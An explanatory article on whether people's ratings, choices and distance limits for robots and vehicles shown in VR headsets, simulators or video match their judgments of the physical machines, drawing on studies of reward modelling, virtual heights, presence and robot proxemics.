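# Do people's judgments of robots and vehicles in simulation hold in physical reality?

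## What it means for a judgment to transfer

Engineers who build robots and automated vehicles need to know how close, how fast and how abruptly a machine can move before people object. Testing this with people next to the machine is expensive and can injure someone, so researchers often show the machine in a virtual-reality headset, a driving simulator or a video instead. *Simulated judgments* are the ratings, choices or limits that people give about a machine they encounter only in such a display. A simulated judgment transfers if people would judge the same behaviour in the same way with the physical machine beside them.

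An experiment by de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, shows why it matters whether judgments transfer. Wearing a headset, each participant stood at a marked spot on a virtual floor and watched a small wheeled robot drive twice from the same start to the same goal, along two different paths. The participant then picked the path they preferred. The researchers used the choices of 31 people, given in the headset and on ordinary screens, to fit *reward models*, functions that score behaviour by how well people are likely to like it. They then trained robots to score highly. Those robots drove only in simulation. The natural next step is a physical robot in a shop or a hospital corridor, which would pass people at a distance that other people had preferred in simulation.

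*CHOP* (2026) gathered over a million choices between possible robot paths through recorded scenes, trained navigation software on them, and ran it on a physical four-legged robot among obstacles. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies that trained robots on people's feedback and concluded that the field currently collects this feedback on computer simulations and mock-ups of the intended workplace.

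### Ratings, choices and limits

People can give their judgment in three forms. A rating places one behaviour on a scale, such as discomfort from 1 to 5. A choice between two behaviours shows which one the person prefers and is recorded as a *preference label*. An *acceptability threshold* is the value beyond which a person finds a behaviour unacceptable, such as the smallest distance at which a robot may pass.

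Even within one setting, people's choices and ratings can disagree. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes an old result from psychology in which people choose A over B but rate B higher. Ratings also depend on how each person uses the scale. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, one annotator's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65, and the share of scores at the ends of the five-point scale ranged from 10% to 81% across annotators. When the annotators compared items in pairs, their rankings agreed more closely.

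Suppose a headset makes every robot feel a little less threatening, so all the discomfort ratings fall. People may still choose the same path out of two, because an equal drop in both ratings does not change which is lower. But they may let the virtual robot come closer than the physical one, because a threshold depends on how uncomfortable a single approach feels. A threshold can also transfer when a preference does not. Someone might refuse any pass closer than 80 centimetres in both settings, yet prefer a wide curve in the headset and a direct line in the room, since both paths stay well beyond that distance.

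The wording and timing of a question also affect the answers, and a careless comparison can attribute that effect to the headset. Coroiu and colleagues had 44 people sort virtual crates while a humanoid robot carried crates nearby. A pop-up asked whether the robot had kept sufficient distance. When the pop-up appeared automatically after every third crate, 93% of answers were favourable on average, compared with 78% when people opened it themselves. This 15-point gap arose even though everyone wore the same headset. Coroiu and colleagues suggest that the automatic prompt came just as people finished a task, which may have made them more generous, and that "sufficient" was a weak word because the robot's safety stop always prevented a collision.

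### What changes between a headset and a room

*Immersion* is what the equipment delivers to the senses: field of view, head tracking, sound and motion. *Presence* is a person's feeling of being in the displayed place. *A Separate Reality*, a review from the University of Barcelona, compares immersion to wavelengths of light and presence to the colour a person sees, which may differ between two people looking at the same light. The review divides presence into place illusion, the sense of being there, and plausibility, the sense that the events are really happening. People experience both even though they know that they are not there and that the events are not happening.

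A simulation can easily lose plausibility in ways its designer may not foresee. Doctors who consulted with virtual patients complained that they could not read the computer screen on their virtual desk. Someone who works with industrial vehicles might similarly be put off by a virtual loader with the wrong engine sound, while a student would not notice. Greater immersion therefore does not guarantee better judgments. Klüver, Herrigel and colleagues (2015), in *The behavioral validity of dual-task driving performance*, cite experiments in which drivers did better, or found the ride more realistic, when the simulator reproduced 60 to 70% of the car's sideways motion than when it reproduced all of it.

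*Physical co-presence* means being in the same physical space as the machine. Virtual-reality researchers use "copresence" to mean the illusion of sharing a virtual space with another person or character, which a headset can produce strongly without a physical robot. Physical co-presence seems to matter in its own right. Li (2015), in *The benefit of being physically present*, surveyed 33 experiments with robots and virtual characters. People responded more favourably to a robot in the room than to the same robot on video, and found it more persuasive. When both were on a screen, it made no difference whether people saw a real robot or an animated character. The survey covered social robots and flat screens, so it doesn't show how much a headset would narrow the gap between video and physical presence.

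Several things change at once when a person takes off the headset and walks into the room:

- The senses served. A headset supplies sight and usually sound. It does not supply the tremor of the floor under a heavy vehicle, and a simulator on a fixed base supplies no felt acceleration.
- Bodily risk. A virtual robot cannot hit anyone. People often react to it anyway, but they know.
- Viewpoint. One of the screen displays that de Heuvel and colleagues used showed the scene from above, with a wooden mannequin in the participant's place. The robot's distance from the mannequin is easy to read from there, but nothing approaches the viewer.
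- Whether the person can act. The participants who judged those paths watched a recording from a fixed spot. A person in a corridor can step aside, and may mind a close pass less for that reason, or more if the robot then blocks the way.

If people's judgments differ between the headset and the physical room, the difference is the combined effect of all of these factors, except any that the researchers held constant.

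### Relative and absolute validity

Driving-simulator researchers faced the same problem decades ago, and their terms for it are useful here. In *Driving Experience and Task Demands in Simulator and Instrumented Car*, Blaauw (1982) had inexperienced and experienced drivers follow a straight road in both a stationary simulator and an instrumented car. He distinguished *absolute validity*, where simulator and road give the same values, from *relative validity*, where the differences between conditions have the same order and direction. Speed control had both kinds of validity. Steering had good relative validity but lacked absolute validity, which Blaauw attributed to the missing sensation of sideways movement. Inexperienced and experienced drivers also differed more clearly in the simulator than in the real car.

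Blaauw measured driving, but the distinction also applies to opinions, and Klüver and colleagues explicitly include subjective evaluations in their definition. They also note a dispute over the weaker term. Some later authors require the *size* of the differences to match too, and Klüver and colleagues agree. The table uses invented discomfort ratings for three robot paths to show why this matters.

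| Path | Reality | Simulation with an equal shift | Simulation with the order kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| B | 3 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| C | 4 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

In the equal-shift column, every rating is 0.7 too low but the differences between ratings are all correct, so the simulation has relative validity by any definition. Whether it has absolute validity depends on the margin of error the researchers set beforehand. It passes if they allowed one point and fails if they allowed half a point. In the last column, the order is correct, which satisfies Blaauw's definition of relative validity, but the gap between A and B has shrunk from 1 to 0.2.

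Whether the equal shift does any harm depends on the use. A designer who wants to pick the best path can ignore it. But suppose that people object to any path with a discomfort of 3.5 or more. In reality that rules out path C, and in the simulation all three paths pass. Klüver and colleagues make the same point about cars: most experiments compare conditions and need only relative validity, while setting the point at which a driver-assistance system should intervene takes absolute values. (The threshold could still survive if people in the simulator also lowered the level at which they object, by the same 0.7. Nobody can tell that from the ratings alone, so researchers have to ask for the limit itself in both settings.)

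### From choices to a trained robot

Training a robot takes far more trials than any person could judge, so it cannot be trained directly on people's answers. The usual remedy, from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), is to fit a reward model to people's choices and use the model to score the trials. Participants in that study watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and said which they preferred. The researchers asked for comparisons instead of scores because people found comparisons easier in some of the tasks.

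The reward model gives each behaviour a number r, in their case the sum of the predicted rewards over the steps of the clip. The numbers translate into choices through a formula that statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r(A) - r(B))))

If the two rewards are equal, people should choose A half the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, they should choose it about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. In chess ratings, a difference in points likewise corresponds to a probability of winning.

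Fitting uses the formula to infer scores from people's choices. The model starts with arbitrary scores, and for each label the software computes the probability the model gave to the option the person chose. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. It is about 0.1 if the model gave the chosen option 90%, and 2.3 if it gave it 10%. The software then adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because raters make mistakes even on easy pairs.

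The next part is the *policy*, the rule that turns what the robot senses into what it does. A reinforcement-learning algorithm lets the robot try things out, scores each attempt with the reward model, and shifts the policy towards whatever scored well. In the 2017 system, this whole process ran in a loop, and people compared new behaviour while the reward model and the policy kept changing.

The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding a constant to every reward does not change the result. Christiano and colleagues note that comparisons do not determine the scale's zero point, so they set the average reward to zero. Suppose the reward is the discomfort rating from the table with its sign reversed. Under the equal shift, A's reward is 1 higher than B's in both settings, people choose A 73% of the time in both, and the two sets of labels lead to the same reward model.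 In the last column, the difference is only 0.2 and A's share falls to 55%. Most people still choose A, but a model fitted to those labels would give A and B nearly equal rewards. The stricter definition of relative validity is therefore the relevant one for reward modelling.

According to Ghafouri and colleagues, this procedure assumes that people have a preference, that the task captures it, and that pooling the answers of people who disagree recovers something true. Training on simulated judgments adds the assumption that a preference about the displayed robot is also a preference about the physical one. The fitting cannot test this assumption, because the label is an A or a B whether the person saw the robot in a headset or in a physical corridor.

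### Answers that change by themselves

Suppose a person picks path A in the headset and path B in the room. The headset may have caused the change, but people also change their answers when conditions stay the same. *Test-retest agreement* is how often the same person gives the same answer to the same question under the same conditions. Any comparison between settings has to be judged against this baseline.

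Two answers from the same person won't always match if each choice is partly random, even when the person's underlying preference stays the same. If someone picks A with a probability of 88% each time, independently, two answers match 79% of the time (0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12). If the probability is 73%, they match only 61% of the time.

In two studies, people who compared the same pair twice gave the same answer 68% to 89% of the time. *FARPLS* (2024) had people compare videos of a robot arm moving cans, and repeated ten earlier pairs later in the session. People using a plain interface repeated their answer 79% of the time, and a second group, whose interface highlighted collisions and other details, did so 89% of the time. Consistency may be lower over longer gaps. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people compare chatbot answers and do so again three days later. They favoured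 the same answer in 68% of 75 repeats. The rate was 74% where they had first called that answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better.

The participants of de Heuvel and colleagues gave the same answer in the headset and on the overhead video 69% of the time. If their test-retest agreement was 79%, as with the robot arm, the change of display lowered agreement by about ten points. If it was 68%, as with the chatbots, the change may have had no effect. We can't tell which is the case, because nobody judged a pair twice in the same display and both test-retest figures come from other tasks. A sound comparison of headset and room needs people to repeat their judgments in each, because they may be more consistent in one than in the other.

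High agreement between repeated judgments does not prove that they transfer. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will look perfectly reliable while answering a different question from the one intended. Similarly, participants in a headset could consistently judge a robot's path by how tidy it looks, then judge a real robot's path by how close it comes to them.

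### The same people or separate groups

In a *within-subject* design, each person judges the machine in every setting, while a *between-subject* design uses a separate group for each setting. De Heuvel and colleagues used a within-subject design and randomised the order of the displays. Klüver and colleagues used a between-subject design and needed 310 drivers to fill six groups of 50 to 53, one for a real car and one for each of five simulators.

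Only a within-subject design can show that a person changed their mind. Suppose half of the participants choose A in the headset and B in the room, while the other half do the opposite. Every participant has changed their answer, but two separate groups would show an even split in both settings. The within-subject design also removes differences between people from the comparison, which is a large gain because people use rating scales so differently. Greenwald (1976), in *Within-Subjects Designs*, gives the removal of these differences as the general argument for the design.

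When each person judges both settings, the first encounter affects the second. Greenwald lists practice, sensitisation and carry-over as such effects. Someone who has stood beside the physical robot and watched it stop in time will remember this when they put on the headset, so their judgments in the two settings may agree more closely than a newcomer's would. Randomising the order spreads these effects evenly but does not remove them. Comparing only the first setting each person met removes them, but it makes the experiment between-subject and leaves half the data unused.

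Using separate groups avoids carry-over, but their ratings may not be directly comparable. In a 1999 experiment, people who rated how large the number 9 is gave it a higher rating than other people gave 221. *Illusory inconsistencies in judgment* (Leong, McKenzie and colleagues, 2019) traced the effect to the 1–10 response scale and the instructions. A group that rates a robot in a headset and a group that rates it in a room may also interpret a 4 differently. Choices are less affected, because each participant compares A with B directly and the researchers then compare only the share of each group that chose A.

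## Danger people know is unreal: real and virtual heights

People who judge a virtual robot through a headset know that it cannot hit them, and that knowledge alone might change their judgment. Heights are a good way to study this effect because researchers can, at little risk, compare how the same people respond to a real balcony and to a virtual one they know they cannot fall from.

### The same people on real and virtual balconies

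In *Height Effects in Real and Virtual Environments*, Simeonov, Hsiao and colleagues (2005) wanted to know whether safety researchers could study falls from roofs and scaffolds without putting people on them. Their 24 volunteers, none of whom feared heights, visited the floor of a tall laboratory hall and two balconies, 3 and 9 metres up. They also visited a virtual copy of the hall at the same three heights. The copy filled three walls and the floor of a small room, and shutter glasses gave the images depth. The volunteers wore the glasses in the real hall too, so that their field of view was about the same in both. Some started in the real hall and others in the virtual one.

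At each height the volunteers rested, then leaned over a railing and looked down. They estimated the height and rated, from 0 to 10, their anxiety, the risk of falling and how badly a fall would injure them. Sensors recorded their heart rate and skin conductance, which rises with sweating. Then they stood still on a plate that measured how much they swayed, sometimes with a foam pad under their feet.

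| Measure | Real balconies compared with virtual ones |
|---|---|
| Anxiety | Rose with height in both; no significant difference (p = 0.15) |
| Risk of falling | Very low in both |
| Severity of injury | Rose with height in both; higher on the real balconies |
| Estimated height | Too high in the real hall, about right in the virtual one |
| Skin conductance | Rose by about 14% on the real balconies and 11% on the virtual ones (p = 0.07) |
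| Heart rate | Rose on the real balconies, did not change on the virtual ones |
| Sway on foam, looking into the distance | Equivalent at height; greater in the virtual hall at ground level |

Simeonov and colleagues have only weak evidence for counting anxiety and skin conductance among the similarities. A p-value of 0.15 means that chance could fairly easily produce a difference this large. To claim that the two settings are the same, researchers need an *equivalence test*, which checks whether a difference is smaller than a margin fixed in advance. Simeonov and colleagues used a margin of 10% either way and calculated a 95% confidence interval, the range of differences that fit the data reasonably well. The settings count as equivalent if the whole interval lies inside the margin. An interval from 2% to 8% lower would show equivalence. An interval from 2% to 30% lower would be inconclusive,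 because the true difference could be inside or outside the margin.

The test was inconclusive for both anxiety and skin conductance. The skin conductance response was 22 to 24% smaller on the virtual balconies, but the experiment was only large enough to detect big differences reliably.

The injury ratings are easier to interpret. Height accounted for 56% of the variation in them, and whether the hall was real or virtual accounted for 6%. People ranked the balconies the same way in both halls but thought a virtual fall would hurt less, so the virtual hall had relative but not absolute validity. An engineer could use it to learn which balcony people consider more dangerous, but might overestimate the greatest height at which they would agree to work.

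People rated the virtual fall as milder, and they also thought that the virtual balconies were lower. Simeonov and colleagues connect the two results. If they are right, the display may have caused the whole difference, rather than people's knowledge that the fall could not happen. People estimated the heights accurately in the simulation but overestimated them in the real hall. A simulation that corrects such errors can fail to reproduce people's real-world judgments, because the errors affect those judgments.

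We can learn very little from the agreement about the risk of falling. The volunteers stood behind a railing, so the sensible answer was close to zero in both halls, whatever they thought of the simulation.

The only match between real and virtual heights that passed an equivalence test was in balance, and it is misleading. People standing on foam swayed about equally on the real and virtual balconies when they looked into the distance. But at ground level they swayed more in the virtual hall, so the display made them unsteady even when it showed no height. Height therefore added less sway in the virtual hall, which a test of the balconies alone would not have shown.

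### A pit in the floor

Heart rate stayed flat on the virtual balconies, but it rose in a more frightening virtual scene described in *Physiological Measures of Presence in Stressful Virtual Environments* (Meehan, Insko and colleagues, 2002). People wearing a headset practised carrying objects around an ordinary virtual room. Then a door opened onto a second room with a large unguarded hole in the floor, a drop of about 6 metres, surrounded by a walkway about 60 centimetres wide. Some users of this environment refused to go past the doorway, while a few walked straight out over the hole. In the two experiments that measured heart rate, it averaged 6.3 beats per minute higher in the second room than in the practice room.

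People reacted more strongly to the virtual pit when they could feel a real edge under their feet. In one of the experiments, 52 people visited the pit on two days, and on one of those days they stood on a real wooden platform less than 4 centimetres high, with their toes over its edge where the virtual drop began. Their heart rate rose by 7.6 beats per minute with the platform and by 4.9 without it. A step that low is not dangerous, so the platform probably increased the reaction by making the virtual edge more convincing.

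From 15 frames per second upward, smoother images also strengthened the reaction. Heart rate rose by 2.4 beats per minute more at 20 frames per second than at 15, and by 3.2 more at 30 than at 15. The jerkiest display, at 10 frames per second, did not produce the weakest reaction. People often lost their balance at that speed, and their heart rate jumped by an average of 3.5 beats per minute each time. Meehan and colleagues suspect that discomfort and delayed images added to the stress. A fast heartbeat in a headset can therefore come from a poor display as well as from the danger it shows.

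Reactions to the virtual pit weakened with repetition but persisted even after twelve visits. People also get used to real heights. Someone may likewise react differently to a virtual robot on the first encounter than on the fiftieth, and a rater who compares paths for an hour gives most of their answers after repeated exposure.

Meehan and colleagues did not build a real pit to compare with the virtual one. Instead, they cite patients with a fear of heights whose heart rate rose by 13.4 beats per minute on a real fire escape. Because those patients were phobic and had a different task, the comparison does not show that a virtual height produces half the reaction of a real one.

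*The Effects of Virtual Height Exposure on Postural Control and Psychophysiological Stress* (2022) also reports strong reactions to an unprotected virtual drop. Its 42 participants stood on an open virtual platform that rose as high as 40 metres, and their distress, heart rate and skin conductance all increased. The balconies used by Simeonov and colleagues had railings, and heart rate rose on the real balconies but not on the virtual ones. Perhaps a simulation needs a more extreme danger to produce the reaction that a mild one produces in reality, although the experiments also used different equipment. If so, simulations could understate how people react to a robot passing a metre away, which is a mild danger like a railed balcony.

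### What the two illusions predict

In *Place illusion and plausibility can lead to realistic behaviour*, Slater (2009) argues that people respond realistically to such scenes when they feel both that they are in the place (place illusion) and that the events are happening (plausibility). The place illusion depends on whether the view changes correctly as people move their heads and bodies. Plausibility depends on whether events relate to the person and whether the whole scenario is credible.

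*A Separate Reality*, which updates this account, gives the example of a heavy-looking virtual cube that hangs in the air and suddenly drops. Most people would jump back to protect their toes. In their experience, things that seemed to be falling towards them always were, so it is safest to move first.

This explains the jump well, but its implications are less clear for a rating that someone gives afterwards, with time to remember that there was no cube. It could mean that automatic reactions should match reality but considered judgments may not, or that both should match. The balcony results of Simeonov and colleagues fit neither reading. The first predicts matching heart rates and different ratings, but the results were closer to the opposite: heart rate differed most clearly, while the anxiety ratings showed no clear difference and the injury ratings kept their order.

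The account could still hold if the virtual hall never became plausible, possibly because nothing happened in it. But Simeonov and colleagues did not measure plausibility, and if realistic reactions are the only evidence that the illusion took hold, the illusion cannot be used to predict whether people will react realistically.

More recent experiments also do not show that people's physical responses to virtual heights match those to real heights better than their ratings do. In *Effects of age and arm movement condition on dynamic balance performance* (2025), people of different ages balanced at a virtual height. Their balance differed substantially from that measured at real heights in earlier experiments, while their reported emotions were relatively similar. This compares different people in different studies, so it is much weaker evidence than the balcony results. In *Postural balance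 during standing at varying virtual heights in children* (2026), 46 children reported more fear of falling on a virtual plank 10 metres up than on one at ground level, but the changes in their balance were not statistically significant.

People can also give sensible ratings of a danger they know is absent. *Escalating risk-taking is linked to emotional habituation* (2025) had people walk along a virtual plank in mid-air, and they reported feeling at greater risk the further out they went. This may be partly because they were rating the scene in front of them and ignoring the laboratory floor. A reader can likewise say, without feeling afraid, that a character in a novel would die if she fell from the roof. Any ratings made this way would reflect what people believe about heights, which may not predict how they would feel on a real roof. Someone in a headset could also work out that a robot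 of a certain size ought to stay a metre away, and then want two metres when a real one rolls towards them.

The best evidence that virtual fear carries over to reality comes from therapy. *Virtual reality in treatment of psychological disorders* (2026) reviews trials in which patients face what they fear, physically or in simulation. For fear of heights, two studies suggest that virtual exposure works as well as physical exposure. For fear of spiders, one trial found equal results at first, but the patients who had faced real spiders improved more afterwards. But therapy depends on fear fading over repeated sessions, and a simulation could achieve that while still giving the wrong value for how close people will let a spider or a robot come.

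Simulated dangers can seem worse than real ones. In *Perceived Safety of Workers in Encounters with Large Industrial AGVs* (2026), people felt less safe beside a virtual factory vehicle than beside the physical one.

### Whether a presence score can vouch for a judgment

Many researchers ask participants how strongly they felt that they were in the virtual place, but a high score may not mean that their other answers can be trusted. Usoh, Catena and colleagues tested two such questionnaires in *Using presence questionnaires in reality* (2000). Ten people searched a real office for a box, and ten others searched a virtual copy of it. The researchers argued that people who searched the real office should score higher on a useful questionnaire, but neither questionnaire clearly separated the two groups.

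With groups of only ten, a moderate difference could go unnoticed. But the people in the physical office were as present as anyone can be, so the difference should have been large. A likely reason it wasn't is that each group used the scale by its own standard, since someone in a physical office has no reason to give it the highest score for feeling like an office.

*A Separate Reality* describes two further problems with presence scores. A virtual bar in which a fire broke out had the best graphics the research group had ever used, yet it received some of the group's lowest presence scores. The researchers traced this to one character who kept repeating the same movements. Participants had noticed that the scene was implausible, and a low presence score was their only way to report it. Questions can also create the feeling they are meant to measure. Slater asked people how "colourful" their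 previous day had been, a concept he had made up, and their answers correlated with their other answers just as presence scores do.

Researchers could not tell from even a perfect presence score what the person was judging. At a virtual rock concert, about half of 20 pilot participants perceived events that nobody had programmed, such as audience members staring at them. Some of the women found this frightening. They were clearly absorbed in the scene, but a researcher who took their unease as a judgment of the crowd's programmed behaviour would have been wrong.

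Presence scores sometimes correlate with realistic behaviour. *A Separate Reality* describes an experiment in which virtual patients demanded antibiotics they probably did not need. Doctors who reported feeling more present were less likely to prescribe them. The link was weaker in the pit experiments, where the correlation between reported presence and the rise in heart rate was 0.27 when Meehan and colleagues varied the frame rate and 0.03 when they varied the wooden platform. Neither correlation is strong enough to identify which participants reacted as they would have in reality. In *How we experience immersive virtual environments*, Slater recommends comparing people's responses with ground truth, which for a robot means putting some people next to the physical machine.

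### Touching a virtual robot

The wooden platform gave people something real to feel at the edge of the pit. In *Feel the Presence*, Yu, Hoggenmüller and colleagues (2026) similarly added touch to a virtual encounter with a robot. Twelve people wore gloves that press on the fingers and palms and resist when the hand closes around a virtual object. The researchers compared them with 24 people from their earlier experiment, who had held ordinary controllers. In a virtual street, a robot got stuck, had its path blocked or needed someone to press the button at a traffic light. It asked for help by speaking, showing a sad face or projecting a game onto the ground.

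People helped in 96.3% of trials with the gloves and 96.8% with the controllers, but their other behavior was quite different. Among the people with gloves, four tapped the robot with their hands, three used their feet on it, two dragged it by its flagpole and one gave it a high-five. One participant kicked it when it failed to respond, and attributed this to how tangible the robot had become. Yu and colleagues saw only one tap among the people with controllers, although there were twice as many of them.

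The similar rates of helping are weak evidence that touch doesn't affect the decision to help, because nearly everyone in both groups helped, which left almost no room for a difference. The variety of contact is more informative, but touch may not have been the only cause. Five participants said that the gloves left their hands free, and one said that nobody can high-five a robot while holding a controller. The glove system also came with a 9-kilogram backpack.

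On seven-point scales, people with gloves also liked the robot more than the other group did, by 0.8 points, and scored it 1.0 point higher on affective trust, the emotional side of trust. Their discomfort was only an estimated 0.14 points higher, but the confidence interval ran from 0.38 lower to 0.66 higher, so the gloves could have raised discomfort by more than half a point.

Yu and colleagues found no sign that the gloves changed how the three ways of asking for help compared. They conclude that researchers can use virtual reality without touch to compare robot designs. The study had only 36 people and no equivalence test, so this conclusion has the same weakness as the claim that anxiety was similar on the balconies. Nobody in either group met a physical robot, so the study can't show whether the higher liking and trust are closer to how people would judge one or further from it.

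## How close a robot may come, in a headset and in the room

The distance people want a robot to keep is one of the easier judgments to compare between a headset and a physical room, because people give it in metres rather than points on a personal scale. Researchers move a robot towards someone until that person wants it to stop, or place it at several distances and ask about each. In two experiments with humanoid robots, people kept the virtual robot farther away than the physical one, although they should have let it come closer if they were more relaxed because it could not hit them.

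### Keeping the virtual robot further away

Li, van Almkerk and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing Human-Robot Proxemics between Virtual Reality and the Real World*, compared the distances people preferred from a physical robot and from its virtual copy. (Proxemics is the study of how much space people keep around themselves.) The robot was Pepper, a humanoid on a wheeled base (described in Rui Li's 2018 thesis of the same title). People preferred to be closer to the physical Pepper than to the virtual one, which they found more discomforting. Li and colleagues suggest that this discomfort could explain the extra distance. They advise researchers to find out how people perceive a virtual robot before using it to study interaction.

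Li and colleagues also varied the virtual scene. Some versions looked more familiar to participants than others, but people's preferred distances and impressions of the robot were consistent across versions. This is useful for designers who cannot rebuild every workplace in detail. It does not show that any of the virtual rooms is accurate, because all of them could shift the distance by the same amount from what people would prefer in a real room. The effect of spatial sound, which makes a noise seem to come from a particular place, was less clear, and they call for more research on it.

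In augmented reality, the display adds a virtual robot to the person's view of the actual room. Herzog, Nertinger and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Perceived Discomfort and Proxemic Behavior towards Robots*, had a humanoid service robot approach each of 32 people four times. One approach was by the physical robot, one by an augmented-reality copy of the same size, and two by smaller copies. The order varied from person to person. People again wanted more distance from the virtual robot than from the physical one. The room was real in every trial, so a badly drawn virtual room cannot explain the difference.

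Unlike Li's participants, these people did not report more discomfort with the virtual robot, but they made larger errors when estimating its distance.

Herzog and colleagues also found that people kept the largest virtual robot further away than the two smaller ones. They conclude that results from augmented reality and from the physical robot are comparable in relative terms, so designers could use augmented reality to compare versions of a robot before building them. The experiment gives this only limited support because the physical robot came in one size, and nobody knows whether people would have ranked three physical robots the same way.

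### No clear difference, or the opposite one

Other comparisons did not find the extra distance. *Personal space of humans in relation with humanoid robots* (Yasumoto, Kamide and colleagues, 2011) measured the space people wanted around a physical humanoid and a virtual one, and found no significant difference in the shape of that space. In another experiment by Kamide's group, summarised in Bretin's thesis *Beyond boundaries* (2025), people formed different impressions of a real and a virtual humanoid but wanted about the same space from both.

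In *Do I run away?*, Bretin, Khamis and Cross (2023) tested how people react to a small drone flying towards them. Participants sat in a chair in either a real room or a virtual copy of it with the same furniture. The drone hovered at eye level 4.5 metres away, then flew towards them and stopped 40 centimetres from their face. Nobody had told them where it would stop. It then moved back in five steps. At each position, participants rated their discomfort from 0 to 100 and the distance from -100 (too close) through 0 (ideal) to 100 (too far). The analysis covered 23 people in the room and 18 others in the headset. The thesis gives the full results.

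| Distance of the drone | Discomfort, room | Discomfort, headset | Distance rating, room | Distance rating, headset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 cm | 41 | 47 | -52 | -54 |
| 83 cm | 21 | 32 | -19 | -26 |
| 120 cm | 14 | 26 | -4 | -10 |
| 240 cm | 10 | 21 | 15 | 13 |
| 360 cm | 8 | 19 | 32 | 36 |
| 450 cm | 7 | 14 | 46 | 55 |

People felt less discomfort as the drone moved away, both in virtual reality and in the room, so the distances ranked in the same order by discomfort in each. The two settings did not differ significantly in discomfort (p = 0.31) or in the distance ratings (p = 0.91), and Bretin concludes that virtual reality can replicate real-world results.

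The table gives less reason to trust the values measured in the headset. Discomfort was 6 to 12 points higher in the headset at every distance, but with about 20 people in each group, chance could produce such a gap or hide a larger one. The test of the distance ratings could miss differences for another reason, because it compared the groups' overall ratings, which were 2.9 in the room and 2.4 in the headset. The headset group gave lower ratings when the drone was near and higher ones when it was far away, and these differences offset each other in an overall rating.

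The ideal distance is where the rating crosses zero. If the rating changes in a straight line between 120 and 240 centimetres, that distance is about 143 centimetres in the room and 173 centimetres in the headset. This is a rough estimate from two small groups of different people, but the difference is in the same direction as in the experiments with humanoids.

*Toward Virtual Reality-based Evaluation of Robot Navigation among People*, a pilot study by Grzeskowiak, Babel and colleagues (2020), found the clearest result in the opposite direction. In the virtual version, a person and a physical Pepper robot moved in separate halves of a laboratory but met in a shared virtual room, which the person saw through a headset and the robot detected through simulated sensors. In the physical version, they faced each other directly. In both versions, Pepper rolled slowly back and forth for a minute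 at a time, and the person had to keep the starting distance of 1.5 metres. People stayed 1.39 metres away on average in the physical room and 1.03 metres in the virtual one. Grzeskowiak and colleagues suggest that people were less afraid of a collision in virtual reality.

This is weak evidence about how close people want a robot to be. The researchers could analyse data from only five participants, who had been asked to maintain a given distance, not to choose one. An error in the robot's motion sensors also made the virtual Pepper move faster than the physical one, and some participants could hear the physical robot driving in the other half of the laboratory. But the difference of 36 centimetres is large, and fear of a collision is a plausible cause. Knowing that a virtual robot cannot hit them may well make people willing to come closer, even as something else in the display makes them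 keep farther away.

### When 1.5 metres looks like 1.25

The main candidate for that other influence is that distances look shorter in a headset. *The Relationship Between Time and Distance Perception* (2024) cites an older survey in which people's estimates of virtual distances averaged 71% of the true value. *Distance Perception in Virtual Reality* (Kelly, 2023), a meta-analysis of earlier studies, describes evidence that people judge distance more accurately in modern headsets than in older ones. But *On the strengths and weaknesses of virtual reality in distance estimation* (Kurpinar, Doğan and colleagues, 2025) pooled 77 results from 29 studies published between 2014 and 2024, and found that people still estimate distances less accurately in virtual reality than in the real world. Accuracy varied significantly with the headset's weight, and also depended on the task and the surroundings.

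In *Distance Perception in the Oculus Quest and Oculus Quest 2*, Kelly, Doty and colleagues asked people to say how far away an object on the ground was, both in a real room and in a matching virtual one. Their estimates averaged 94% of the true distance in the real room, 82% in the Quest headset and 75% in the Quest 2.

Part of the cause is probably optical. A headset draws each eye's image from the position of a virtual camera, and the perspective is wrong if that camera is out of place. Zhu, Burlingham and colleagues (2025), in *Errors in Stereo Geometry Induce Distance Misperception*, built a display to introduce such errors deliberately and found that they changed how far away things looked. Pfeil (2021) found that people also underestimate distances in their real surroundings when they see them through cameras mounted on a headset. This may be relevant to the augmented-reality robot,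 which people also kept further away.

Suppose that a person wants a robot to stop where it looks 1.5 metres away, and that the headset makes distances look 83% as long as they are, so a robot at 1.5 metres looks only 1.25 metres away. The person will be satisfied when the virtual robot is at 1.8 metres, because 83% of 1.8 is 1.5. The recorded threshold will then be 30 centimetres too large, even though the person's preference has not changed.

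The same calculation with measured figures must allow for people slightly underestimating real distances too. They judge distances to be 75% of their true length in the Quest 2 and 94% in the real room, so distances in the headset look about 80% as long as they do in reality. Someone who wants a physical robot to stop at 1.5 metres would therefore be expected to stop the virtual one at about 1.88 metres. For the original Quest, the ratio is 87% and the expected distance is 1.72 metres. Using the 75% alone would give 2 metres for the Quest 2, which exaggerates the effect.

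The drone experiment allows a rough check because its participants wore a Quest 2 headset. If the ideal distance in the room was 1.43 metres, the headset group should have preferred about 1.79 metres. Based on their ratings, their ideal was about 1.73 metres.

### Is the virtual robot just more unsettling?

The match is close, but people would also want more distance from a robot that unsettled them. A virtual Pepper might look slightly wrong, move too smoothly or seem less predictable than the physical one. Measuring only the preferred distance cannot show whether people wanted more space because the robot unsettled them or because they misperceived how far away it was.

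Discomfort at long range is more informative. In the real room, discomfort was almost the same with the drone at 3.6 metres as at 4.5 metres. A display that makes 4.5 metres look like 3.6 should therefore add hardly any discomfort, whereas a drone that is unsettling in itself could still bother people at that range. At 4.5 metres, reported discomfort was 14 in the headset and 7 in the room. In the room, it reached 14 only when the drone was about 1.2 metres away, and a headset could not plausibly make 4.5 metres look like 1.2.

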